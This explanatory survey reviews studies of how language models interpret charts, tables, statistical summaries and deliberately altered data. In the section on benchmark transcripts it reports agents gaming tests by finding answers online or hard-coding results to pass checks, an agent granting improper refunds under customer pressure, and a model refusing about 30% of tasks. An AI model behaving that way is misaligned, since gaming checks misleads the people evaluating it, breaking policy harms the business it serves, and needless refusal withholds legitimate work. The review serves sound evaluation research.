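Telescopes observe these objects at scattered times. A star that pulses rapidly can look like random noise on such a plot, because each observation catches it at a different stage. The models recognised at most a third of the stars of one rapidly pulsing type when prompts stressed the physical causes of the patterns, but 53% to 97% when the prompt described how sparse sampling distorts the plot. Some of the failures therefore came from misinterpreting the plot.

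The models still did better with tables than with plots when the times in the tables were shuffled, so the order of the observations cannot account for the tables' whole advantage. The tables also gave the models exact brightness values, which they would have had to estimate from a plot.

The wavelength results are much weaker evidence. Half of the 168 objects were inactive galaxies, so a model that always gave that answer would score 50%. Only Gemini (with either format) and GPT-5.2 (with the table) did better, and only slightly.

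*ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) has 750 multiple-choice questions about real monitoring data from software incidents at the monitoring company Datadog. Vision-language models tended to beat text-only models on these questions. Differences between the models themselves could explain part of that result. The questions may also favour plots, because a vision-language model drafted the answer options from plots and the engineers' discussions, and people then checked them.

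Some evidence also suggests that models use the text on a plot more than the line. In *CaTS-Bench* (2025), models that wrote captions for time series paid attention mainly to axis labels and titles. This can't explain the gains from scatterplots, because Li and colleagues left out axis labels. The finding is still a reason to test models on plots without informative titles, especially titles that state the trend.

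In *Twice Upon a Time*, Zisling, Nochumsohn and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use a second picture of a series alongside its line plot. Their software cuts the series into overlapping stretches and places them side by side as columns of shaded pixels, so that a repeating pattern appears as parallel stripes. It also rescales the values, which removes the original units but makes the pattern look the same whether the series runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 1,000. Adding this picture raised accuracy on a broad benchmark from about 45% with line plots alone to 53.2%. Prediction, reasoning and decision-making improved, while basic perception hardly changed. A model without this training might not be able to interpret the stripes.

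### Agents that draw their own charts

A data agent is a language model that analyses data by writing and running code over several steps. It can draw a chart partway through and look at it before deciding what to do next. In *Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis*, Wang, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents use charts this way.

The ProbeBench benchmark contains 200 questions about business data, each with a target finding that the agent cannot see. The agent starts with a description of the table, the column names and the first three rows. In one condition, it has no tools and must answer from this information. In the other three, it can run code and gets back only printed text, only charts, or both. A language model scores the answer from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the target finding.

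Agents scored much lower without tools. Agents given only charts scored slightly higher than those given only text. The agents with charts did better on changes over time, patterns and anomalies, while those with text did better at looking up numbers and checking conditions.

In the chart-only condition, agents could write code that calculated group averages before drawing them, printed the values above the bars or put a result in the title, so they did not have to judge every quantity by eye. The near-tie is therefore good evidence that an agent can work from charts it has designed, but weak evidence that it can read values from unlabelled marks.

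Agents that could use both formats differed widely in how often they drew charts:

| Model | Tasks with text only | Tasks with text and charts | Score | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 102 | 98 | 79.2 | 18,700 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 143 | 57 | 80.2 | 30,100 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 198 | 2 | 76.2 | 6,800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 198 | 2 | 77.6 | 6,400 |

No agent relied on charts alone for any task. The two that drew charts more often scored between 1.6 and 4 points higher than the GPT agents, but they also took more steps and used far more tokens, so the charts may not explain the higher scores. Claude plotted much more than DeepSeek but scored one point lower. The results by question type are better evidence that the agents missed opportunities to benefit from charts. Charts helped on questions about visual patterns, but access to both formats did not reliably bring that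 benefit.

### Teaching an agent when to plot

Wang and colleagues then developed ChartMind, which gives an agent a library of written advice without retraining the model. To create the advice, they had an agent solve each practice task five times: once freely, once relying mainly on text, and three times relying mainly on charts, each with a different type of chart. This produced examples of chart use even from a model that would normally avoid charts.

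A judge model scored each answer and labelled the important steps as helpful, ineffective or harmful. It assessed the calculations separately from the choice of format. Another agent compared the attempts and wrote general rules. One rule is to use plain text or a small table for a few exact values, and a chart only if it makes a pattern, spread or trend easier to see. Another is to check a chart's values, units and labels against the source table before using the chart.

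The software tested each revision of the rules on a dozen tasks it had set aside and kept it only if the score improved. Eight of 30 revisions passed, and the score rose from 72.5 to 85.4. Some of that rise could be luck, since a revision that happened to do well on those few tasks would stay in the library. Tests on other benchmarks are therefore more informative.

Four models used the same finished library on three benchmarks that played no part in writing it. Their average gains were 3.1 points for writing analytical reports, 3.0 for long explorations without a set question, and 1.0 for questions with exact answers. GPT-5.6 Luna gained most on the reports, and Wang and colleagues also tested the two kinds of rules on it separately:

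| GPT-5.6 Luna's reports | Accuracy | Visualisation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 46.6 | 7.7 | 54.3 |
| Rules about analysis | 50.3 | 10.4 | 58.7 |
| Rules about format | 49.3 | 20.8 | 57.3 |
| Both | 51.2 | 27.6 | 59.8 |

The rules about analysis alone produced most of the overall gain. Adding the rules about format raised accuracy by only 0.9 points more but greatly improved the visualisation score. Teaching Luna when to plot therefore improved how its reports presented evidence more than it improved the accuracy of their conclusions. The library also increased the tokens used per report from 83,000 to about 132,000.

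In *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) make plotting a required step instead of leaving the decision to the agent. Their system, EDAgent, calculates statistics and then, for each important finding, identifies something that could make it misleading, such as a skewed distribution or a single extreme value. It draws a chart to check for that problem, then keeps, qualifies or reconsiders its original interpretation. For example, if EDAgent found that systems A and B had the same mean, it might plot the weekly counts, find the spike in week 8 and withdraw the conclusion that the systems perform alike.

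In a test on 87 datasets, GPT-5.1 gave 87.4% of the reports full marks for factual accuracy and consistency with the charts. But GPT-5.1 had also written the findings, drawn the charts and compared the two. Fu and colleagues warn that a judge may share preferences with the system it grades. They did not compare EDAgent with a version that skipped the charts, so the scores do not show that the checks improved its conclusions. EDAgent currently cannot follow up a surprising chart with a new calculation, as a human analyst often would.

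### Why charts do better here than in claim verification

The results probably differ between studies mainly because the kinds of questions differ. Whether a published claim is true often depends on a small difference between two values, and a table gives both. A model has to combine many values to notice a cluster or a change in trend, and a plot has already arranged them. The better format also changed with the question within ProbeBench and within the anomaly tests, even though the models and the data source stayed the same.

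Tables in papers also differ from the text used in the exploratory tests. They are short, and their numbers have usually been chosen and arranged to make a comparison easy. The tests often replaced the plot with a long list of raw values, which was out of order in the scatterplot experiment. It is easier for a plot to outperform such a list than to outperform a well-designed table, although the light-curve results show that plots do not always outperform the list.

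Model age explains only part of the difference. ProbeBench used commercial models from 2026, and the gap between tables and charts is small for some models of that generation, so near-equal scores are not surprising. But GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 also benefited from scatterplots, and they were no newer than many of the models that had trouble with charts in claim verification.

An agent that draws its own chart also has an advantage over a model that reviews a paper, which has to work with the author's chart. The agent wrote the code that specifies which columns and rows the chart contains. It can also choose a design that suits the question, print the values and redraw anything it cannot read. This advantage cannot explain the results with scatterplots or time series, because researchers supplied those plots.

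Grading may also hide small reading errors. In claim verification, misreading one bar can reverse the verdict. The judge's instructions for ChartMind allow full marks if an answer captures the main finding and contains no error that changes the conclusion. An agent that misreads system A's last count as 12 could still report correctly that its errors jumped in week 8. This grading suits exploratory work, but it is a weaker test of whether the agent read the chart precisely. It cannot explain the results for time-series descriptions, where models did better with plots on multiple-choice questions that needed no judge.

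No study has yet varied these conditions together. A direct test would give a current agent the tables from *Format Matters* as data files and compare its verdicts on the paper's claims when it uses a table, the researchers' chart or a chart it drew itself. Asking the same agent an open question about each dataset would then show how much its judgments depend on being told what to look for.

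## What summaries leave out

The tables and charts compared so far mostly contained the same facts. A summary contains fewer, so a model can interpret it correctly and still draw a wrong conclusion if the summary omits a fact that would have corrected it.

### Different data with the same statistics

In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four small datasets to persuade colleagues that graphs matter as much as calculations. Each dataset in Anscombe's quartet has eleven points with an x and a y value. In all four, the mean of x is 9 and the mean of y is about 7.5. The variance, a measure of spread, is 11 for x and about 4.125 for y. The correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line, is about 0.816:

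r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The best-fitting straight line is also the same. These five numbers determine it, so reporting it alongside them adds no information. Its slope is 0.816 × √(4.125/11), or about 0.5, and it passes through (x̄, ȳ), where x̄ and ȳ are the two means, so its equation is y = 3 + 0.5x.

The points form four very different patterns. In the first dataset they scatter loosely around a rising line. In the second they form a smooth curve that rises until x is 11 and then falls. In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of 0.35, and one point far above it pulls the slope up to 0.5, which *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes as a severe distortion. In the fourth, ten points have an x value of 8 and one has a value of 19. Without that one point, there would be no slope to calculate. "Y tends to rise by half a unit for each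 unit of x" fairly describes only the first dataset.

In 2017 Justin Matejka and George Fitzmaurice published the Datasaurus Dozen, a larger set built on the same idea. Its datasets have 142 points each and nearly the same means, variances and correlations as an earlier dataset whose points form a dinosaur, but their plots show other shapes, such as a star, a circle and a bullseye.

These datasets are well known enough that a model may recognise them, so a correct answer would prove little. Jia and colleagues planted new patterns in public tables partly because models can memorise the originals.

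The same problem occurs in ordinary data. Fu and colleagues use the term summary-structure mismatch for a correct statistic that gives a misleading impression of the data. In one of their examples, the correlation between cars' horsepower and sales was −0.34, which suggests that more powerful cars sell less well. The plot showed a shapeless cloud of cars and, far to one side, a Dodge Viper with about 450 horsepower and low sales. Their system, EDAgent, weakened its conclusion accordingly, but without a new calculation it could not report how much that one car affected the correlation.

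In another example, the mean house price rose from 4.95 million for three bedrooms to 5.73 million for four. The median rose less because a few very expensive houses accounted for part of the difference in means. Even with its visual checks, EDAgent often failed to warn readers fully about problems such as extreme values and small groups. When GPT-5.1 judged EDAgent's reports, it gave only 52.9% of them full marks for such warnings.

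### Results that reverse when groups are combined

Suppose that 200 patients have an illness and half of them take a drug:

| Recovered | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 60 of 80 (75%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Older patients | 6 of 20 (30%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| All patients | 66 of 100 (66%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |

The drug appears to raise the recovery rate by 22 points, but patients in both age groups did 5 points worse with it. The overall rates weight the two age groups differently. Most patients who took the drug were young, and young patients usually recover anyway. If the treated and untreated patients had each been half young and half old, 52.5% would have recovered with the drug and 57.5% without it. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) gives several examples from studies of online behaviour, where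 users differ so much that overall trends can be a poor guide to what any group does.

A model that receives only the bottom row cannot discover the reversal. A model with the full data can, but it has to think of splitting the patients by age. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, tested ten models on 15 kinds of problem in causal reasoning, with datasets of more than 500 rows. The models either answered directly from raw data or wrote code to compute statistics first. These are scores for the category that covers Simpson's paradox and biased selection of cases:

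| Score out of 100 | Raw data | With code |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41.4 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.1 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.7 | 32.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.3 | 4.7 |

Du and colleagues suggest that the stronger models did better with code because they could reason about a few clean statistics instead of hundreds of rows. Weak models often wrote code that failed.

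A model that writes code can still compute the wrong statistic. Across all 15 kinds of problem, o4-mini scored 56.7 with code when the question contained the most hints, such as the name of the variable to adjust for, and 32.8 when it contained none. A model could calculate the 66% and 44% correctly and analyze the data no further. However, the scoring may exaggerate the failures. For Simpson's paradox, an answer earned full credit only if it also explained why the overall result was misleading, so a model that gave only the right conclusion could lose points. All ten models are also old now.

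Other test questions supply the subgroup results. In an example from *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), one university department admits a smaller share of applicants than another overall, but a larger share of both science and humanities applicants. The model has to say whether the first department is less fair. This tests whether the model can interpret a reversal, which is easier than finding one.

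Models can also report a reversal or a bias that the data don't support. Du and colleagues gave models real success rates for research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether the rates showed a bias towards men. Every model they tested either attributed the difference to gender or brought up Simpson's paradox, although a proper analysis supported neither explanation. The differences within disciplines were small enough to be due to chance, but readers can't judge that without the number of applicants behind each percentage.

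Splitting the data can also be wrong. In the drug example, age affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. Suppose instead that the drug works by lowering blood pressure, and an analyst compares patients whose blood pressure was the same after treatment. That comparison would remove the benefit the analyst wants to measure. *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (2023) presents four datasets for which neither statistics nor plots are enough to choose the right analysis. The analyst has to know how the data arose, so a summary of the drug study should record how patients came to take the drug and when each variable was measured.

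### Fitted lines

A line drawn through a scatterplot summarizes the data. Analysts usually choose the line that minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The points normally remain visible, but a reader may follow the line and pay less attention to them.

Plotting software often adds a shaded band to show how uncertain the fitted line's position is. For Anscombe's quartet, the band would be the same in all four plots, because its width at any value of x depends only on the number of points and summary statistics that all four datasets share. The band is calculated as if a straight line were the right shape, so it doesn't show when the points form a curve.

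In July 2026 Posit, a company that makes software for data scientists, published bluffbench2, a test of whether models notice faults in data they plot. The model acts as an assistant that can run R code. After a few routine requests, the user asks for a plot in which a fault has left a subtle trace. The faults include a stuck sensor, swapped columns and measurements in different units. The user never mentions a fault. A model earns a full point for pointing out the trace on its own, and half a point if it does so only after the user asks what it sees in the plot.

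The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%. Posit thinks the models mostly fail to detect the traces, rather than detecting them and leaving them out, because they consistently mention the same kinds of trace when these are slightly more obvious.

Models sometimes added a fitted line and band without being asked, and this seemed to make them much less likely to notice the fault. One example suggests a possible reason. Someone filled in one hospital's missing cholesterol readings with values calculated from a line, so those patients' points line up perfectly within a scattered cloud. A fitted line may run over or close beside them, so their alignment no longer looks strange.

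This does not prove that the lines cause the failures, because the models chose when to add a line and may have done so more often on plots where the fault was harder to see. Giving models the same plots with and without a line would show whether the lines are the cause.

Fitted results can also help. The curves and statistics that Jia and colleagues supplied improved answers to questions about how columns affect an outcome. But accuracy at finding faults in the data stayed at about 84%, even though the supplied material included reports on outliers and missing values.

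### Descriptions in place of images

Readers who know the formula for a statistic know what it leaves out, because it always discards the same things, but they usually cannot tell what the writer of a description left out.

Trivedi, Titiya and colleagues (2025), in *MMTABREAL*, measured the effect on 500 real tables that contain images such as flags, club badges, maps and small charts. They asked 4,021 questions that depend on the images. In one condition, a model's captions replaced the images. In another, people checked and corrected text that identified each image or described it precisely. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash:

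| Exact answers (%) | Question names the pictured thing | Answer is the pictured thing | Image needed for a step in between | Question about colour, shape or position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images removed | 19.5 | 26.6 | 15.3 | 12.9 |
| Captions | 30.1 | 29.7 | 18.9 | 21.4 |
| Images in their cells | 31.6 | 34.4 | 20.3 | 26.3 |
| Whole table as one image | 30.2 | 38.4 | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| Checked text | 54.7 | 59.9 | 43.7 | not tested |

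Scores with captions were higher than with neither captions nor images, but in every column of the results they were lower than with the images themselves. They were 1 to 5 points lower than with images in their cells. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost more on questions that needed an image for an intermediate step. On those questions, it scored 19.7% with captions, 24.6% with images in their cells and 33.8% with the whole table as one image.

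Trivedi and colleagues blame the captions' lack of detail, since the captioning model was not given the questions. One question is about the badge colour of the football club with 60 points and a negative goal difference. A caption that names the club but omits the badge's colour would suit most questions about the table but be useless for this one.

The models did much better with the checked text than with the images, so replacing an image with words is not harmful in itself. But the comparison favors the text, because people had already made sure that each face or flag had the right name. The models also saw a worked example before answering from the checked text, but not before answering from captions or images.

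A model that checks a summary against its source can miss what the summary leaves out. In AbsenceBench, a test described by Willison (2025), models receive a text and a copy with parts removed, and must identify what is missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.4 on number sequences and 87.3 on poems, but 30.9 on proposed changes to software. Omissions are probably harder to find in a summary than in a copy, because a summary also rewords its source.

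### Benchmark scores and transcripts

Scores for AI systems are summaries too. *Performance is not enough* (Biecek, 2023) presents a counterpart to Anscombe's quartet, with four prediction models that make equally large errors on test data but describe the relationships in it differently. A score leaves out even more for AI agents, which may take hundreds of steps before a benchmark records a pass or a fail. The transcript, or log, records those steps.

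*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covers 21,730 runs of agents on nine benchmarks. The researchers used a language model to search some of the transcripts for particular behaviours, and checked a sample of its findings. In eight cases, agents on a web-search benchmark had found the benchmark's answers online. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. One ready-made agent for a customer-service benchmark contained actual test questions among its examples. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results.

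A failing score also doesn't show why the agent failed. An agent that declines to answer scores zero, and so does one that leaks a customer's credit card number. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so some low scores were not entirely the agent's fault. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute audit of 6,390 transcripts, in which one model had refused about 30% of the tasks. A benchmark that counts refusals as failures would make that model look less capable than it is.

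Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline customers and has to follow a written policy. The errors included contradictions between the policy and the official answer, ambiguous instructions and faulty data. The benchmark's main score estimates how often an agent would succeed on all five attempts at a task. Across 13 models, it averaged 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% on the tasks without errors.

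These figures imply an average score of only 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues began by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed, so removing the faulty ones was almost certain to raise the score. But they checked each task by hand, and an agent should not lose points for following the policy it received.

In 13 of the valid tasks, the customer presses the agent to break the rules. On these tasks, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade, although the two models had similar overall scores. An airline that compared only those scores would miss this difference.

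A summary of a transcript may not be an adequate substitute for the full text. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, adding full transcripts raised the share of a benchmark's known flaws that one model found from 83.3% to 91.7%. Results were inconsistent on another benchmark, for which only summaries were available. This evidence is weak because the two benchmarks differ in other ways and the gain may be a single flaw, since the percentages are consistent with finding 11 of 12 flaws instead of 10.

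### Which summaries to keep

The runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used more than 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 each, which is too much for anyone to read in full. Models also become less reliable as their input grows, as the document tests described earlier showed, and they make arithmetic mistakes that they would avoid if given a correct statistic. Kirgis and colleagues argue that having a model search transcripts still costs less than running more evaluations. They recommend checking a sample by hand, since the model's labels are themselves a summary.

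A few more numbers can make a summary much safer. These are the lowest, middle and highest values in Anscombe's quartet:

| Dataset | x: lowest, median, highest | y: lowest, median, highest |
|---|---|---|
| Loose line | 4, 9, 14 | 4.26, 7.58, 10.84 |
| Curve | 4, 9, 14 | 3.10, 8.14, 9.26 |
| Line with one high point | 4, 9, 14 | 5.39, 7.11, 12.74 |
| One point far to the right | 8, 8, 19 | 5.25, 7.04, 12.50 |

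The four datasets no longer look alike. In the last one, the lowest and middle values of x are both 8 and the highest is 19, so a reader would want to know how many points lie in between. The high maximum of y in the third is a reason to check for an outlier. The curve in the second is still hard to recognise, but subgroup averages make it clearer. For x values of 4 to 6, 7 to 11 and 12 to 14, the average y rises from 5.7 to 7.4 to 9.5 in the first dataset, while in the second it rises from 4.7 to 8.5 and then levels off at 8.7.

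Summary statistics can miss the shape of a dataset. *Persistence Norms and the Datasaurus* (2023) compares the Datasaurus, whose points form a dinosaur when plotted, with a random cloud that has the same means, spread and correlation. The vertical quartiles, which divide the points into four equal groups by height, are also close, at 25.3, 46.0 and 68.5 for the dinosaur and 24.5, 46.5 and 68.0 for the cloud. No short list of statistics for each variable would reveal the dinosaur, so judging shape requires the plot.

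For most other judgments, a summary should at least give counts, a measure of spread, the extremes and results for the subgroups that matter. Counts help a reader tell a real difference from chance, and subgroup results expose a reversal like the one in the drug example. Extremes matter most when a single case can decide the question, as with the safety claim about system A. For an agent benchmark, this would mean reporting the number of tasks and attempts, results by type of task, separate counts of refusals and technical failures, and the most harmful action in any run. Reporting the most harmful action would distinguish the agent that declined to answer from the one that leaked a card number.

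## When the data contradict what the model expects

A language model can have every relevant fact and still base its conclusion on its prior expectation, which is what it would predict about a dataset before receiving the data. This expectation comes either from what the model learned about the data in training or from a title or column name that suggests a pattern.

Suppose the columns for systems A and B were headed "stable release" and "beta". A model would probably expect the stable release to make fewer errors. If it then wrote that the stable release made fewer errors every week, the sentence would read like a description of the table and be right about seven weeks out of eight. A reader couldn't tell from it that the model had overlooked the 11. When an expectation matches the data completely, the answer is correct, and an accuracy score can't show whether the model based it on the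 data or the expectation. Researchers therefore alter the data so that the two lead to different answers.

### Plots of secretly altered data

Posit's bluffbench, the predecessor of the fault-finding test described earlier, shows models plots that contradict what they expect. *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025) gives an example using mtcars, a small table of car models that comes with the programming language R and appears in many tutorials. Before the test, hidden code subtracts each car's horsepower from the highest horsepower in the table. The most powerful car now has a value of 0, so a plot that normally shows fuel efficiency falling with horsepower shows it rising. The model writes code to draw the plot, receives the image and describes it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all reported that efficiency fell.

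Bluffbench has three conditions. The first has 11 tests that use famous datasets altered like this one. The second has 13 tests that use invented data whose variable names suggest a pattern that the data lack. The third is a control with neutral names such as `x` and `y`. According to Posit, in November 2025 the three models scored under 10% on the altered famous datasets, 50% to 65% on the invented data, and 67% to 85% on the control.

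One of the invented datasets records students' weekly study hours and exam scores. The two have almost no correlation, but scores jump for students who studied 20 to 25 hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified that group of high scores, and its answer also described slightly better scores on average with more study. A reader could not tell which of the two statements came from the plot.

Newer models did better on the control but largely failed on altered versions of famous data. Altman and Couch (2026), in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, report that GPT-5.2 described 100% of the neutral plots correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. When the models received only the image and did not write the code, the scores were 97%, 100% and 87%. In one test, the data were altered so that larger diamonds were cheaper than smaller ones, and no model ever reported it.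 Claude Opus 4.5 described a "strong positive relationship" between size and price.

Altman and Couch conclude that the models can see the plots well enough. In a later talk, *Agents for correct transparent and reproducible data analysis*, Couch and Altman (2026) mention an agent that correctly reported three cyan points in a plot, a detail it could hardly have guessed. The neutral condition alone does not prove their conclusion, because it uses different plots. A stricter control would show the altered diamonds data again with the columns renamed, which one of the attempted remedies came close to doing.

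### Attempts to make models follow the plot

In that remedy, a second copy of the same model, with no access to the conversation, first described the plot under instructions to ignore the axis labels and describe only the visual pattern. Its descriptions were fairly accurate, even for the altered famous data, but the first model mostly doubted or ignored them. In the diamonds test, the first model still reported a rising trend even though the second copy had correctly described a falling one. The failure therefore came after the image had been read, when the first model had to reconcile the description with what it expected.

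Altman and Couch also put the correct description at the start of the model's reply, so that the model had to continue from it. The score rose, but mainly because the grader gave credit for the inserted text, which the model usually went on to contradict.

Another remedy was to have the model write a memo about the plot's visual features before interpreting it, as if it knew nothing about the subject. This raised accuracy to 92% with plausible new data, and combining the memo with up to 2,000 tokens of extra reasoning also helped with those data. None of the remedies helped with famous data that had been altered, and Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on them never rose above about 10%.

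Telling the model to ignore labels produced good descriptions, but an analysis needs the labels because they give the units, the variables and the reason for making the plot. A model that ignored them could report that y falls as x rises without noticing that this pattern is strange for diamond prices.

### Higher scores in 2026

The best score on altered famous data rose quickly as companies released new models:

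| Model | Released | Correct on altered famous data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33 |
| Gemma 4 26B | March 2026 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73 |

Posit calls the benchmark nearly saturated. Fable 5 might have scored higher, because nearly all of its failures came on tests that triggered a biology safety filter, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered those instead. But the benchmark is small. All six percentages are consistent with a total of 33 answers, or 11 tests run three times each, so the last two models differ by about two answers. Posit expects a human data scientist to score close to 100%, though it gives no human results.

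The test is also easier than real work. The model has one tool and no long instructions, and it interprets the plot right after drawing it. A real agent may draw its plot hundreds of messages into a session full of automatic reminders. Posit has published the test and written about it, so newer models may have been trained on it or may recognise that they are being tested.

Posit's later work removes some of these doubts. While building bluffbench2, Posit tried the same trick in longer and messier sessions and found, to its surprise, that it mostly no longer fooled current models. Posit also tried the reverse, in which the model altered the data and the software secretly plotted the original relationship. Models reliably noticed that their change had not taken effect. Posit gives no scores for either experiment, and only a month earlier it had written that the best models still struggled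 with counterintuitive patterns in long sessions.

Current models therefore seem much more willing to report a strong trend they did not expect, but they still miss subtle oddities. Posit (2026) reported that the top score on bluffbench2 was still about 16% in August 2026, with the open model Kimi K3 at 13.46%. So a high bluffbench score is no evidence that a model will notice a subtle fault in the data.

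### Charts that contradict known facts

In Bluffbench, the model writes a description that a grader has to judge. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy*, instead used multiple-choice questions in which one option matches the chart and another matches the real world. In a typical question, the chart swaps the sizes of Mars and Jupiter, and the model has to choose which planet is larger. The researchers gave 15 models 48 of these questions, with the options in 120 different orders.

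Two controls used the same questions. One replaced the names on the chart with neutral labels, to measure whether the model could read it. The other left out the chart, to measure whether the model knew the fact. The first is the matched control that bluffbench lacks, and it shows how much the names alone change the answers:

| Percentage of answers | Neutral labels: match the chart | Real labels: match the chart | Real labels: match the known fact |
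|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3 | 90.8 | 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 79.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3 | 49.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.1 | 38.1 | 50.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.8 | 17.5 | 57.8 |

GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B read the neutral charts about equally well, but GPT-5.5 scored 26 points lower with real names and Qwen scored 35 points lower. Gemini's score fell by less than four points. Lee and colleagues set every model's reasoning to the lowest level available, so the same models might follow the chart more often in normal use.

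To compare models that differ in skill, Lee and colleagues calculated an index for each question:

index = (V − F) / (V + F)

V is the rate at which a model chose the chart's answer, divided by its rate of correct answers with neutral labels. F is the rate at which it chose the known fact, divided by its rate of correct answers without a chart. Both measures correct for guessing. If a model chose the chart's answer 60% of the time and the fact 30%, and scored 80% with neutral labels and 90% without a chart, V would be 0.75, F would be 0.33 and the index about 0.38. The index ranges from −1 for a model that always follows its knowledge to 1 for one that always follows the chart.

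Nine of the 15 models had a positive index, but only four were clearly above zero. The index can also mislead because it adjusts for how well a model reads neutral charts. Qwen3-VL-8B read even those badly, so its index is slightly positive although it chose the known fact 47.2% of the time and the chart's answer 32.6%. A user who wants to know how often the model will contradict a chart needs the unadjusted percentages.

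Thirty people answered the same questions without knowing that the charts were false. They chose the chart's answer 60.8% of the time, less often than the best models, but their mistakes did not tend towards the known fact. They chose the known fact less often than guessing would predict, and all 30 favoured the chart overall.

Instructions to trust the chart worked for only some models. They moved Qwen3-VL-32B's index from −0.50 to 0.60 but had no detectable effect on GPT-5.5's. On one question about the revenues of IBM and Facebook, GPT-5.5 followed the chart 97% of the time without the instruction and 29% with it.

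Qwen3-VL-32B relied more on the chart, not less, when it was instructed to put known facts first. Its typical answer grew from 7 tokens to 212, and the longer answers usually began by going through the chart's contents. Lee and colleagues suggest that having to compare the chart with the facts made the model read the chart. That would also explain why the memo helped in bluffbench.

These results make scores on visualization literacy tests harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 answered 80.1% of questions correctly on the original test, whose charts mostly agree with reality, and 66.2% on a version with random data. The first score may overstate how well the model reads charts because it could answer some questions from memory, and the second may understate it because the model read some charts correctly but still answered from memory.

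### Familiar charts with new data

A model may also remember a particular chart from a public benchmark, along with the answer to its question. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *CHARTOGRAPHER*, tested for this by changing a chart's data while keeping its design and its question. They had a model rebuild published charts as plotting code, drew ten new versions of each and computed the new answers from the data. They also redrew each chart with its original data, which separates the effect of the new numbers from that of the redrawing. The final set has 440 questions from three benchmarks. These are the averages for nine commercial models:

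| Percentage | ChartQA | CharXiv | ChartMuseum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original chart | 91.6 | 59.2 | 56.7 |
| Correct on the redrawn chart, same data | 92.2 | 65.0 | 57.1 |
| Correct on the redrawn charts, new data | 88.6 | 61.6 | 44.7 |
| *If correct on the original:* correct on new data | 92.9 | 72.6 | 57.9 |
| A different wrong answer | 6.6 | 21.4 | 32.7 |
| The old answer, now wrong | 0.5 | 6.0 | 9.4 |

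On ChartMuseum, which has the most demanding visual questions, changing the data lowered accuracy by 12 points, although redrawing the chart alone did not lower it. But only about a fifth of the failures in the lower half of the table repeated the old answer. In most of the others, the model responded to the new chart and got it wrong. Some new versions were harder. In one, the month in which a line peaks no longer had its own axis label, so the model had to work it out. A model that got the original right by luck would also tend to fail on the new versions.

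The repeated answers look more like memory. Jiang and colleagues had a judge model score, from 0 to 100, how much each explanation reused claims about the original chart. GPT-5.4's explanations averaged 89.1 when it repeated its old answer and 59.2 when it gave a new wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named watching television as the longest-lasting "time waster" on both versions of a chart of activities by age, and its explanation for the second version fitted the first better. But two explanations of the same answer will naturally overlap, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim to have proved memorization.

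### Altered tables and data files

Giving a model data as text tables does not stop it from relying on what it expects. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) swapped well-known facts, such as capitals, stadiums and citizenships, in a database of football players, clubs and countries, while keeping the tables consistent with one another. They told the models to use only the tables and asked them 214 matched questions about the real and altered versions.

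The effect depended on how much work the question required. When GPT-5.4-mini had to read one row, it did equally well with true and altered facts. When it had to link several tables, it did 10 points worse with the altered facts, and when it also had to sort, count or compare records, it did 19 points worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did only about 5 points worse with the altered facts on the hardest questions. Wang and Liu read the explanations for the changed answers and found that many relied on real-world knowledge instead of the table.

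Agents that compute their answers from data files can have the same problem. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents measurements from thousands of individual cells and asked 18 biology questions, such as which type of cell uses a certain gene most. They edited the files to remove the evidence for the right answer or to support a different one, and checked each edit with a statistic chosen in advance.

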